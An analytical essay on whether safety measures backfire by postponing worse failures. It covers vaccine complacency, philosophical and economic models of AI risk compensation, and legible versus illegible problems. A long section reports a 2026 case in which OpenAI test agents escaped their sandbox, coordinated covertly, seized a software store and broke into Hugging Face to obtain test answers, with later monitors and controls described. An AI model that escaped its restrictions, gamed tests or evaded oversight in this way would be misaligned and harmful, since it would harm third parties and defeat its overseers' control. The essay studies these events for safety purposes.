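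Elsewhere, ordinary obstacles may matter more. *COVID-19-related disruptions and measles vaccination uptake among children attending urban health centers* is a study of mothers in the Moroccan city of Guelmim. It found that 69% of children whose mothers could easily reach a clinic had the measles vaccine, compared with 36% of those whose mothers could not. Whether mothers thought measles was serious had only a borderline association with vaccination.

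Still, fear of side effects and complacency can work together. A parent who slightly fears the measles vaccine may accept it during an epidemic and refuse it when the disease seems impossible to catch. If a pollster asks her why she refused, she will truthfully mention side effects. A better test than polling is to see what parents do when a disease comes back.

Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, tested whether outbreaks of whooping cough, which are more common than measles outbreaks, increase vaccination. She compared vaccination among American children starting kindergarten with the number of cases in the same county the year before, adjusting for permanent differences between counties and for national trends. A large outbreak cut the share of unvaccinated children by 28%, or 1.2 percentage points. Vaccination did not appear to be related to later outbreaks, which makes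 it more likely that the outbreaks caused the change. The first few cases had the most effect per case, as if parents had thought the risk was zero until they heard of a case. The results for measles were similar but less precise.

This is good evidence that corrective pressure exists and that vaccination can weaken it. The effect is modest, though. If measles outbreaks had the same effect, even a large outbreak in every county would restore less than half of the 2.8 percentage points of MMR coverage lost since 2019–20.

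New Mexico had 99 cases in a 2025 measles outbreak. Doctors and nurses there gave 55% more MMR doses between January and late September than in the same period of 2024, according to *Measles Outbreak* by Stanislawski, Romero and colleagues. Doses for adults nearly quadrupled and doses for children rose by 18%, but statewide vaccination coverage hardly changed. The state also ran 60 mobile clinics, a helpline and a publicity campaign, so fear of measles cannot explain the whole increase in doses.

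Nationally, the outbreaks of 2025 did not reverse the decline in vaccination. According to the CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, the share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in the school year that began that autumn. Most counties had no outbreak, and Oster's results come from years when vaccination was less of a party-political issue. An outbreak also puts less pressure on people to vaccinate if they distrust those offering the vaccines. In the West Texas community where a large outbreak began in January 2025, many people distrusted outside institutions and were reluctant to deal with public health workers, and many cases probably went unreported (*Notes from the Field*).

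The rarity of measles therefore probably explains part of the decline in vaccination, but distrust and politics explain its timing better. The harm so far is also small compared with what the vaccine achieved. Before the vaccine became available in 1963, measles killed 400 to 500 Americans in a typical year. Parkinson reports that state health departments have counted at least 15 deaths in 2026, which is 3% to 4% of the old toll in a much larger population.

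## The argument that AI safety measures make the first serious failure worse

AI systems become more powerful every year, whereas the measles virus is about as dangerous to an unvaccinated child today as it was in 1960. An AI failure that safety measures postpone could therefore do more damage when it comes. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) base an argument on this. They accept that AI could destroy humanity, but conclude that many of the measures meant to prevent this increase the danger.

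### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen and colleagues describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from higher up might kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

They then apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

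1. *Certain failure*: a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. *Comparison*: AI will probably be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. *Common decency*: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Only the first premise requires certainty. The argument still works if higher falls are worse on average, even though the climber might land on pillows from high up or on spikes from low down. Cappelen and colleagues exempt most ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, which does not make scalpels more dangerous over time, or locking a door, which does not produce stronger burglars.

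In this argument, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. That would be a terrible disaster, but a small accident compared with human extinction.

In a forest, the hazard grows because small fires have stopped. AI becomes more powerful because companies keep improving it, and they may do so whether or not it has accidents. An early failure can therefore reduce the danger only if it makes people stop, slow down or learn something.

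### Whether a serious failure is certain

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure without the safety measure would do 1 unit of harm, and a later one with the measure would do 10. If failure is certain either way, the measure adds 9 units of harm. But if the measure also brings the chance of failure below 10%, the expected harm falls below 1 unit and the measure is worth having. If the later failure would be 1,000 times as bad as the early one, the measure has to bring the chance below 0.1%.

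Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject this premise *optimists*, and give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough. The first is *bottlenecking*. Every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, and each of these can only be made so reliable.

Several imperfect safeguards can together miss far fewer dangerous events than each would miss alone. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous events and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If they always fail together, 10% do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines which safety techniques share weaknesses. For example, a sudden jump in capability could defeat several at once, and techniques that use one AI system to monitor another could fail if the two collude. Bottlenecking is a serious problem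 to the extent that safeguards share such weaknesses, and nobody has shown that they all do.

The second reason is the *perfection barrier*. Safety requires precision, and each improvement is harder than the last, much as hitting the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting a dartboard ten times its size. A powerful system can do damage without being precise. This is a reasonable point about how hard safety is, but the measure in the example only has to bring the chance of failure below 10%, which doesn't require perfection.

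The third is *equilibrium fluctuation*. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if more powerful AI helps people make AI safe enough to keep safety and danger evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes exceed safety by chance, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

Suppose safety starts ten steps ahead of danger, and each year one of them gains a step on the other. If each is equally likely to gain, danger is certain to catch up eventually. But if safety gains 60% of the time, the chance that danger ever catches up is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. The argument is correct for an exact balance, but it fails if safety has even a modest advantage.

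A low chance of failure is not enough if the damage grows quickly. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year. The chance of ever having a failure is then just under 2%. But if the damage from a failure doubles every year, each year adds the same expected damage as the one before, and the total expected damage grows without limit. Cappelen and colleagues think something like this is possible. If the damage stops growing at some maximum, such as extinction, the total stays finite and the optimist can be right. They doubt that extinction is the maximum, since an AI could enslave and torture people forever.

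None of this shows that failure is certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires arguments about catastrophe to identify how the harm would happen and explain why the relevant safeguards would not contain it. Cappelen and colleagues give general reasons to expect safeguards to fail eventually, but they do not examine particular safeguards.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), which Cappelen and Hawthorne later wrote with Simon Goldstein, lists four ways humanity might survive: the science may turn out to be too hard, governments may ban the most dangerous research, AI may have goals that prevent it from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. This does not contradict the earlier premise, because humanity could survive in any of these ways and still suffer a failure that killed 10,000 people. But if the science stalls or a ban holds,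 AI stops becoming more powerful, and postponing a failure no longer makes it much worse.

### Limiting the damage

Others accept that AI will fail and want to limit the harm when it does. Cappelen and colleagues call this *mitigation* and compare it to putting a net under the climber. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think mitigation faces the same barriers as prevention, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it, much as smoothing out the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond would take extraordinary precision.

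Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation could do harm by changing when failures happen. If it delays them, they will be worse, because AI will be more powerful by then. Even if it leaves the average date unchanged, it could spread the possible dates over a wider range. If the damage accelerates as AI becomes more powerful, that spread raises the average damage, because a failure that comes a year later adds more damage than one that comes a year earlier avoids. But they give little reason to expect mitigation to spread out the dates.

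Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to the rock could be "a great idea". The handles help the climber get higher, but she can grab one as she falls, so the fall may do less damage even though it starts from further up. Many AI safety measures could work like handles. A monitor that shuts down a misbehaving system, for instance, might prevent some failures and cut others short. The argument does not apply to such a measure if it reduces the damage by more than the extra power adds.

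### Whether the first failure is the one that matters

People who want less total harm may have reason to accept a worse first failure. If a safety measure replaces ten failures that each cause 1 unit of harm with two that each cause 3, the first failure is three times worse, but total harm falls from 10 units to 6. Cappelen and colleagues dismiss the hope of having fewer disasters because more time between disasters makes the next one worse, but as this example shows, people can still be better off with fewer, worse disasters.

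They discuss three replies of this kind, which they call *holism*. In one, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone can save only the village. Doing so makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, because it now hits the town, but saving the village is still obviously the right thing to do.

Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village. They reply that the later attacks are certain in this story, whereas an AI catastrophe is not, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that if AI seems safe, it may attract more money and become dangerous sooner. These points are fair, but they make the case depend on what happens after the first failure. Letting the village burn would reduce expected deaths only if it lowered the chance of losing the town by more than 2,000/30,000, or about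 7 percentage points, assuming the city's risk stayed the same.

The same break-even condition applies to AI. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a later one would do 10. The early failure reduces expected harm only if it lowers the chance of the later one by more than 10 percentage points.

An early failure that killed 10,000 people would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by slightly more than one in 800,000, since about 8 billion people are alive. But a safety measure that lowered the chance by the same amount would be just as valuable. The measure should therefore be judged by whether it makes extinction more or less likely, and the premise about the first failure does not establish which.

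Another reply is that people learn from failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe an odd version of this reply, in which a bad fall teaches the climber more than a mild one, so giving her chalk leads to a more useful lesson. They answer that if chalk makes each climb worse, it also makes a series of climbs worse. That would be true if the climbs were independent, but what the climber learns on one climb affects the next.

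In a footnote they consider the view that the failure with safety measures would end all climbing, while the failure without them would be too mild to do so. They call this "somewhat naive" but admit that they have no decisive answer. The view seems no more naive than assuming that the mild failure would be enough. A climber with broken bones has to stop, whereas an AI failure may not injure anyone who builds AI. The Texas City refinery kept running through decades of fatal accidents.

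The threshold of 10,000 deaths partly addresses this worry. That is more than three times the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001, to which governments reacted strongly. But a higher threshold makes a failure less certain to occur. If the threshold were ten deaths, failure would be close to certain, but few governments would stop AI development because of it. Cappelen and colleagues say that other definitions would also work but that "the choice is delicate", and it is hard to find one that makes both parts of the argument plausible.

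In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an early accident could help campaigners win a ban on more powerful systems. They also point out that a ban would be difficult, since the whole world would have to agree to it while each country had reasons to carry on. Replying to critics, they add that a ban in Europe alone might have no effect on the United States or China.

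The last kind of holist thinks that AI will do enough good to justify even a high risk of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a deadly virus. But they reason similarly about aircraft. They accept that maintenance checklists may have led to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but reply that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash. In aviation, then, failures were certain and safety measures made some of them worse, but the measures were still worth having. Cappelen and colleagues can fairly say that no aircraft carries millions of people, and that they would be more worried if one did.

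### Whether a pause is a safety measure

Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. Philosophers seem to have published few direct replies, and most of the criticism has come from informal discussion online. One reader asked whether the argument was "just assuming the conclusion". That charge is too strong, because certain failure does not by itself imply that safety measures are harmful. However, a footnote gives a more careful version of Getting worse, which holds that ranking actions by the expected height of the fall gives the same order as ranking them by how badly things are likely to go overall. Accepting that version leaves little else for the argument to prove.

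A second objection is that many people who worry about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, want companies to pause or stop. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber where she is. If the pause lasts, AI will be no more powerful at its first failure than it is today, so Comparison is false for this measure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

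It is less clear whether the argument applies to a temporary pause. If researchers spend the pause making AI safer and companies then resume building more powerful systems, the first serious failure may come later and do more harm.

Another critic pointed out that companies are rushing ahead even without a promising way to make AI safe. If so, safety measures may do little to speed them up. But part of Comparison still holds, because even a company that develops AI at the same pace will have more powerful systems when it first fails if safety measures prevent failures that would have happened earlier.

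A related argument does not assume that failure is certain. According to a reply by the philosopher Kirk-Giannini, Yum argues that making AI systems share human goals will probably make people less safe overall, because malicious people could use those systems to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns.

### A developer who uses up the extra safety

The economist Philip Trammell has modelled a different way for safety work to backfire, one that doesn't require assuming that AI will fail. In his model, a developer releases a more capable system when safety work has made each level of capability less dangerous. This is risk compensation, which seems to cancel only a small part of the benefit of seat belts on ordinary roads.

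Let *C* be how far the system's capability exceeds the highest level that is completely safe, and let *S* be the amount of safety work that other people have done. Humanity survives the release with probability

*P* = *e*^(−*C*/*S*).

More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it. If everyone dies, the developer gets 0. If humanity survives, the developer gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the new system. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximize

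(*C* + *k*) × *e*^(−*C*/*S*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 0, so the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*. (If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer takes no risk at all and chooses *C* = 0.) The probability of survival is then

*P* = *e*^(−(*S* − *k*)/*S*) = *e*^(−1 + *k*/*S*).

If *k* is 0, the developer considers life without the system no better than death. The probability of survival is then 1/*e*, or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. Doubling the safety work leads the developer to choose twice as much capability, which cancels the gain in safety.

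If a developer would rather live without the system than die, *k* is positive and safety work makes survival less likely. The table shows the results when *k* is 1. Its last column gives the value to an outsider who gets the same benefit from capability but values life without the system at 10.

| Safety work *S* | Capability *C* | Chance of survival | Expected value to the developer | Expected value to the outsider |
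|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 | 7.7 |

Safety work lets the developer gain more capability for the same risk, and the developer responds by pursuing so much more capability that it accepts a lower chance of survival. This choice is rational, because each increase in safety work leaves the developer better off by its own standards. The outsider is worse off because it values survival more than the developer does. Someone who shared the developer's values would welcome the safety work even though it made extinction more likely.

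The exact figure of 37% comes from the formula Trammell chose. If the probability of survival is instead 1 − *C*²/*S*, and *k* is 0, the developer always chooses a level of capability that gives a two-thirds chance of survival, so safety work still has no effect on that chance.

### When a developer would compensate fully

The model assumes that more capability is always worth having and always available. Suppose instead that *C* cannot go above 3, because no one can build a more capable system yet or because it would cost too much to run. With *k* at 1, survival still falls to 47% as safety work (*S*) rises to 4. After that, the developer can't compensate by adding capability, so survival rises to 69% when *S* is 8 and to 90% when *S* is 30.

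Trammell thinks safety improvements first increased the number of plane crashes and later reduced it. If aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early improvements made flying worthwhile, which led to more flights and more crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response, because it would save passengers only a few minutes. Heroin may still be at the stage where making it safer would increase deaths. It kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its dangers put most people off, but if it were only as harmful as alcohol, it might become popular enough to kill more people than it does now.

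Full compensation is therefore likely when the developer both prefers life without the system to catastrophe and is holding back a lot because of the danger. Trammell does not claim that AI developers meet both conditions, and expects compensation in most fields to be only partial. Even where compensation is eventually complete, people are safer until developers respond.

The most direct objection is that concern about risk does not seem to restrain AI developers much. If a company would release its best system whatever the risk, safety work cannot lead it to take more risk and only makes the release less dangerous. Trammell largely agreed about the systems available at the time, but expected safety work to encourage more risk-taking once companies could build systems that promised enormous benefits at a large risk.

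*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two competing firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. Safety work that made the risk seem low enough could therefore restart a race.

But people in a race may pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants play a game in which unsafe choices paid more and moved them ahead faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Its main finding was that falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, safety work would change their decisions less than it does in Trammell's model. The participants risked only their own winnings, though, so the experiment is weak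 evidence about companies that could harm everyone.

### Safety work that informs developers

Trammell's *S* makes a system safer, but much of what people call safety work helps developers learn how dangerous a system is. *Evaluations*, for example, test what an AI system can do and how it behaves. If a developer learns from an evaluation that a system is more dangerous than expected, they have a reason to hold back.

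Suppose, in the model, that *k* is 0 and the developer believes others have done twice as much safety work as they really have. The developer chooses *C* = 2*S*, and the real probability of survival is *e*⁻², or about 14%. An evaluation that corrected the mistake would raise that probability to 37% without making any system safer. One critic of the model added that shared evidence makes it less likely that the most optimistic developer will press ahead alone.

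If an evaluation misses an AI system's worst faults, the developer may see a good result and release a system it would otherwise have held back.

Trammell suggests that a government could also limit compensation by requiring more safety work and capping capability at the same time. Another of Trammell's suggestions is to concentrate on systems that companies would have released anyway. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the regulation of a company that builds a general system and of the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak standards for the specialists alone can backfire, but suitable standards for both the company and the specialists improve safety and performance.

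### Whether the argument proves too much

Some AI researchers reply that if the mere possibility of risk compensation were a good reason to withhold a safety measure, nearly all safety work would be a mistake. Engineers in other fields seldom worried about risk compensation when they designed safer products, and they still reduced the total danger.

People who worry about compensation answer that AI differs from those products. Companies can build an AI system without understanding it, whereas car makers usually know how a car might fail. Car makers can also learn from crashes, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct mistakes. And because one AI system can do many kinds of work, it can fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Fixing the known faults could then make AI seem much safer while leaving most of the danger in place.

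These are good reasons to check for compensation in AI, but they do not show that it is large. If it were, ending all safety work should make companies much more cautious, yet one of the researchers who raised the objection doubted that this would slow them down much. The record in other fields does not prove that compensation in AI is small, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think compensation cancels the benefit.

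Most people who make this argument want researchers to consider risk compensation when choosing what to work on, not to stop safety work. They disagree with their opponents mainly about how much technical work can achieve. Some expect a catastrophe unless countries coordinate to slow AI down, whatever researchers do in the meantime. They think work that makes AI look safer may do harm by weakening the case for slowing down. Their opponents think technical work can lower the risk even if companies never slow down. This disagreement is close to the dispute over whether failure is certain, and Trammell's equations cannot settle it.

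## Repairing visible faults in AI systems while hidden ones remain

Researchers tend to repair the faults that everyone can see. A company may then release a system with other faults that nobody in charge understands. People who fear that safety work makes AI look safer than it is often have this problem in mind.

### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai (2025) sorts problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. If they understand a problem, such as a chatbot giving out recipes for nerve gas, Dai calls it *legible*, and they are unlikely to deploy the system, or let others deploy it, until the problem seems to be solved. They may well deploy a system despite an *illegible* problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai's list of less legible problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*,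 includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger of relying on AI for safety research if it is bad at philosophy.

If leaders delay deployment until legible problems are solved, solving one brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent extinction and may make it more likely. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before deploying.

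Suppose researchers will fix a visible fault in five years and a hidden one in eight. An extra team could fix either fault two years sooner, or spend its time convincing leaders that the hidden fault exists. The table shows how many years people would use the system with each fault unfixed. In the first case, leaders wait to deploy until they know of no unfixed faults. In the second, they deploy in year three regardless.

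| What the extra team does | Visible fault, if leaders wait | Hidden fault, if leaders wait | Visible fault, if they don't wait | Hidden fault, if they don't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Solves the visible fault sooner | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Solves the hidden fault sooner | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Convinces leaders that the hidden fault exists | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If leaders wait to deploy a system until the faults they know about are fixed, fixing the visible fault sooner exposes people to the hidden one for two more years. If leaders would deploy it anyway, fixing the visible fault only helps, and convincing them that the hidden fault exists achieves nothing.

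Several of Dai's readers doubted that leaders wait for visible faults to be fixed before releasing AI systems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot had praised Hitler. Another reader said the post had made them care slightly less about stopping AI from helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Visible faults like this can also kill people, so caring less about them would be a mistake if companies were going to release the systems anyway.

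Work on a visible fault can also lead researchers to a deeper one. Dai attributes a version of this objection to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher: people may have to learn how to align today's AI systems before they can align much more capable ones. Dai replies that there may be still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Even if there are, work on visible faults could be worth doing if researchers learn enough from it to make up for the time lost when systems are deployed sooner.

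One reader thought Dai had understated the danger, because progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. Training a model against a sign of misbehaviour can remove the sign but leave the behaviour. This version of the argument doesn't depend on leaders waiting, since the fault becomes harder to find even if the release date stays the same.

A related argument assumes that some leaders will not wait. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where P(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe, warns that only cautious companies may adopt new safety measures, which would slow them down and let reckless companies take the lead. The essay concedes that reckless companies might also adopt some of the measures, or might lose time to their own failures. It proposes campaigning for rules that bind every company. Such rules would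 stop reckless companies from gaining an advantage, but regulators could not write them for faults they do not understand.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said in a 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes* that even successful alignment research might "give people a false sense of security". He gave this as one of many ways a sensible-looking project could do harm. The person who compiled the excerpts doubts that anyone can weigh such effects well enough to say whether a project helps on balance. This is a reason to be cautious about Dai's conclusion too, because whether his result is positive or negative depends on how leaders behave.

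### Whether safety work replaces what companies would have done

A 2026 argument is about who would have repaired a fault if outside researchers had not. Its claim is that two *equilibria* regulate safety effort, meaning that effort tends to return to a certain level after something pushes it up or down.

Commercial incentives set one of these levels. Companies want models that follow instructions and do not embarrass them, so they will pay for enough safety work to get such models. If a charity pays for the same work, companies can spend less of their own money.

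When AI systems fail in public, companies, governments and voters worry more and put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, and people worry less. Outside researchers who prevent failures therefore also prevent some of the worry that would have led to more safety work.

Suppose a company will tolerate two public failures a year and needs 100 safety researchers to stay within that limit. If charities pay for 20 more researchers doing the same work, the company can cut its own safety staff to 80 and still have only two failures a year. On this view, charities would make AI safer only by paying for more than 100 researchers.

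The argument does not apply to work that companies have no commercial reason to do, or that leaves the number of visible failures unchanged. Examples are very ambitious alignment research, methods for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty, and political campaigning. The argument also stops applying once AI systems could take over, because a failure might then leave nobody able to respond. After that point, measures that catch a misbehaving system inside the company become very important.

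This argument resembles Wilde's theory that drivers return to a target level of risk, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Nobody seems to have shown that AI companies cut their safety staff when outsiders do more safety work. A company that got the work of 20 researchers for free might keep 90 of its own 100, which would preserve half the benefit. Public worry may fade after a failure, but a law passed in response usually stays in force. The argument is a better reason to check whether a company would have done the work anyway than to think ordinary safety work is useless.

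### What OpenAI had already repaired

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They found a way out and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this.

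The intrusion at Hugging Face was a small accident compared with the worst that AI might do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced the affected passwords and keys, strengthened its defences and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and called the incident unprecedented.

OpenAI's models had escaped their restrictions before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the disclosure, describes a model designed to work for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one case its users told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website, as the task's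 instructions required.

OpenAI suspended access to that model, turned its failures into new tests, trained it to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that could pause its work. When staff replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them and missed only minor ones. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious escapes over the following weeks. The repair was thorough but covered only one setting. OpenAI had left such safeguards off for the hacking test because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

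Repairs to the test environment itself were narrower. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other in an internal software store and used it to reach the internet | One team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Investigated an alert and decided that the test need not stop |
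| 4–7 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, closed the holes they had found and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Found another way out, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect this until later |
| 19–21 July | Broke into part of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and told the public |

The repairs in early July closed particular holes but did not address the agents' tendency to look for them. Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, which would have given the agents a reason to keep looking. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that, during training, the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings when its tools did not work and had sometimes earned rewards for doing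 so.

The repairs also allowed testing to resume, which is a small-scale example of Dai's argument. The broken software store was a legible problem, and it stopped the test. Staff fixed it and restarted the test on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The mistake was restarting before anyone had dealt with the agents' behaviour. Continuing the test with the store still broken would not have made anyone safer.

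### Who knew

The warning signals did not reach everyone at OpenAI. Responders had learned about the message board by 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know in early July that it existed or why it mattered.

Senior OpenAI executives may have had an earlier warning. A *New York Times* investigation, whose opening is reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reports that two employees emailed them months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new precautions followed. Another employee told *Time* in July that models had escaped before and staff always tried to patch the holes,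 but that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI did not realise at first that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

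Much of this was a failure to act on signals rather than a loss of them, as at the Texas City refinery. Staff saw some of the escapes in May, which nobody had suppressed, but the tests continued.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused training on some of its most advanced models, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*. It also delayed its next model, Astra. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

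On 27 June, responders let the test continue after an alert because they saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that would have helped only if the team had acted.

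Several state attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's sent it a subpoena. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to demand records. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026) quotes his concern that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit of the incident. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation the next day. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and said the company had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

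Members of Congress also put forward several bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed that AI developers publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits. A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down quickly.

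It is hard to say how many of these bills the incident caused. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* warns that it may be too soon to credit the break-in, and Obernolte and Trahan had been revising their proposals for some time. The year before, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill on testing advanced AI. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to an Anthropic researcher's recent resignation over safety. It adds that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have repeatedly failed in Congress.

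### What the record shows about lost signals

From May to early July, OpenAI's staff saw agents escape and mostly responded by repairing the software store. After the public learned of the break-in, the company stopped training some models and gave staff firmer instructions to pause. This difference fits the claim that visible failures drive safety effort. It also suggests that a company that quietly patches each escape keeps the warning to itself and avoids much of the pressure to change.

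The contrast could have other explanations. The July break-in was more serious than the known escapes in May, so OpenAI might have responded more strongly even if nobody outside the company had heard of it. It had, after all, suspended its long-running model without public pressure.

The record does not show that the repairs made the break-in more likely, which would require knowing what would have happened without them. If OpenAI had left the holes open and kept testing, the agents could have reached Hugging Face at least as easily. If the company had been unable to repair the store, it might have abandoned the test or moved it to another system with similar weaknesses.

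Hindsight may also make the early signals look clearer than they were. People have searched the months before July for signs of trouble, but OpenAI has not published a count of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If responders had investigated fifty such alerts that year and all the others were harmless, their decision on 27 June would look less careless.

Outsiders know little about why staff decided as they did. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the responders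 in June misunderstood the danger, lacked the authority to stop the test or wanted to avoid a delay.

Outsiders also do not know how many other escapes there have been. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. The July break-in became public because Hugging Face noticed it, announced it and went to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its models were involved. Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Employees had known for weeks, but Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

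## Getting the warning without the accident

Outsiders learned that OpenAI's agents were escaping from tests only after the agents had broken into another company. In other fields, people have found ways to get such warnings before anyone is harmed. These methods matter because the argument that suppression backfires assumes that nothing else does what small accidents do. A substitute only has to do what the accidents did in that system, whether that was reducing a built-up hazard, giving a warning or creating pressure for repairs.

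### Burning a forest on purpose

Prescribed burning is a direct substitute for small wildfires. A crew clears a line around a plot, waits for a day when wind and moisture are within the limits in a written plan, and lights a test fire. If the test fire burns as expected, they burn the rest of the plot. The burn removes dead wood and young trees but leaves most of the large ones.

*Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of wildfires that had crossed both treated and untreated ground in the conifer forests of the western United States. Severity was 62% to 72% lower where crews had used prescribed fire, with or without thinning first, or had thinned the trees and burned the debris in piles. Thinning alone reduced severity less, because it leaves much of the fuel on the ground.

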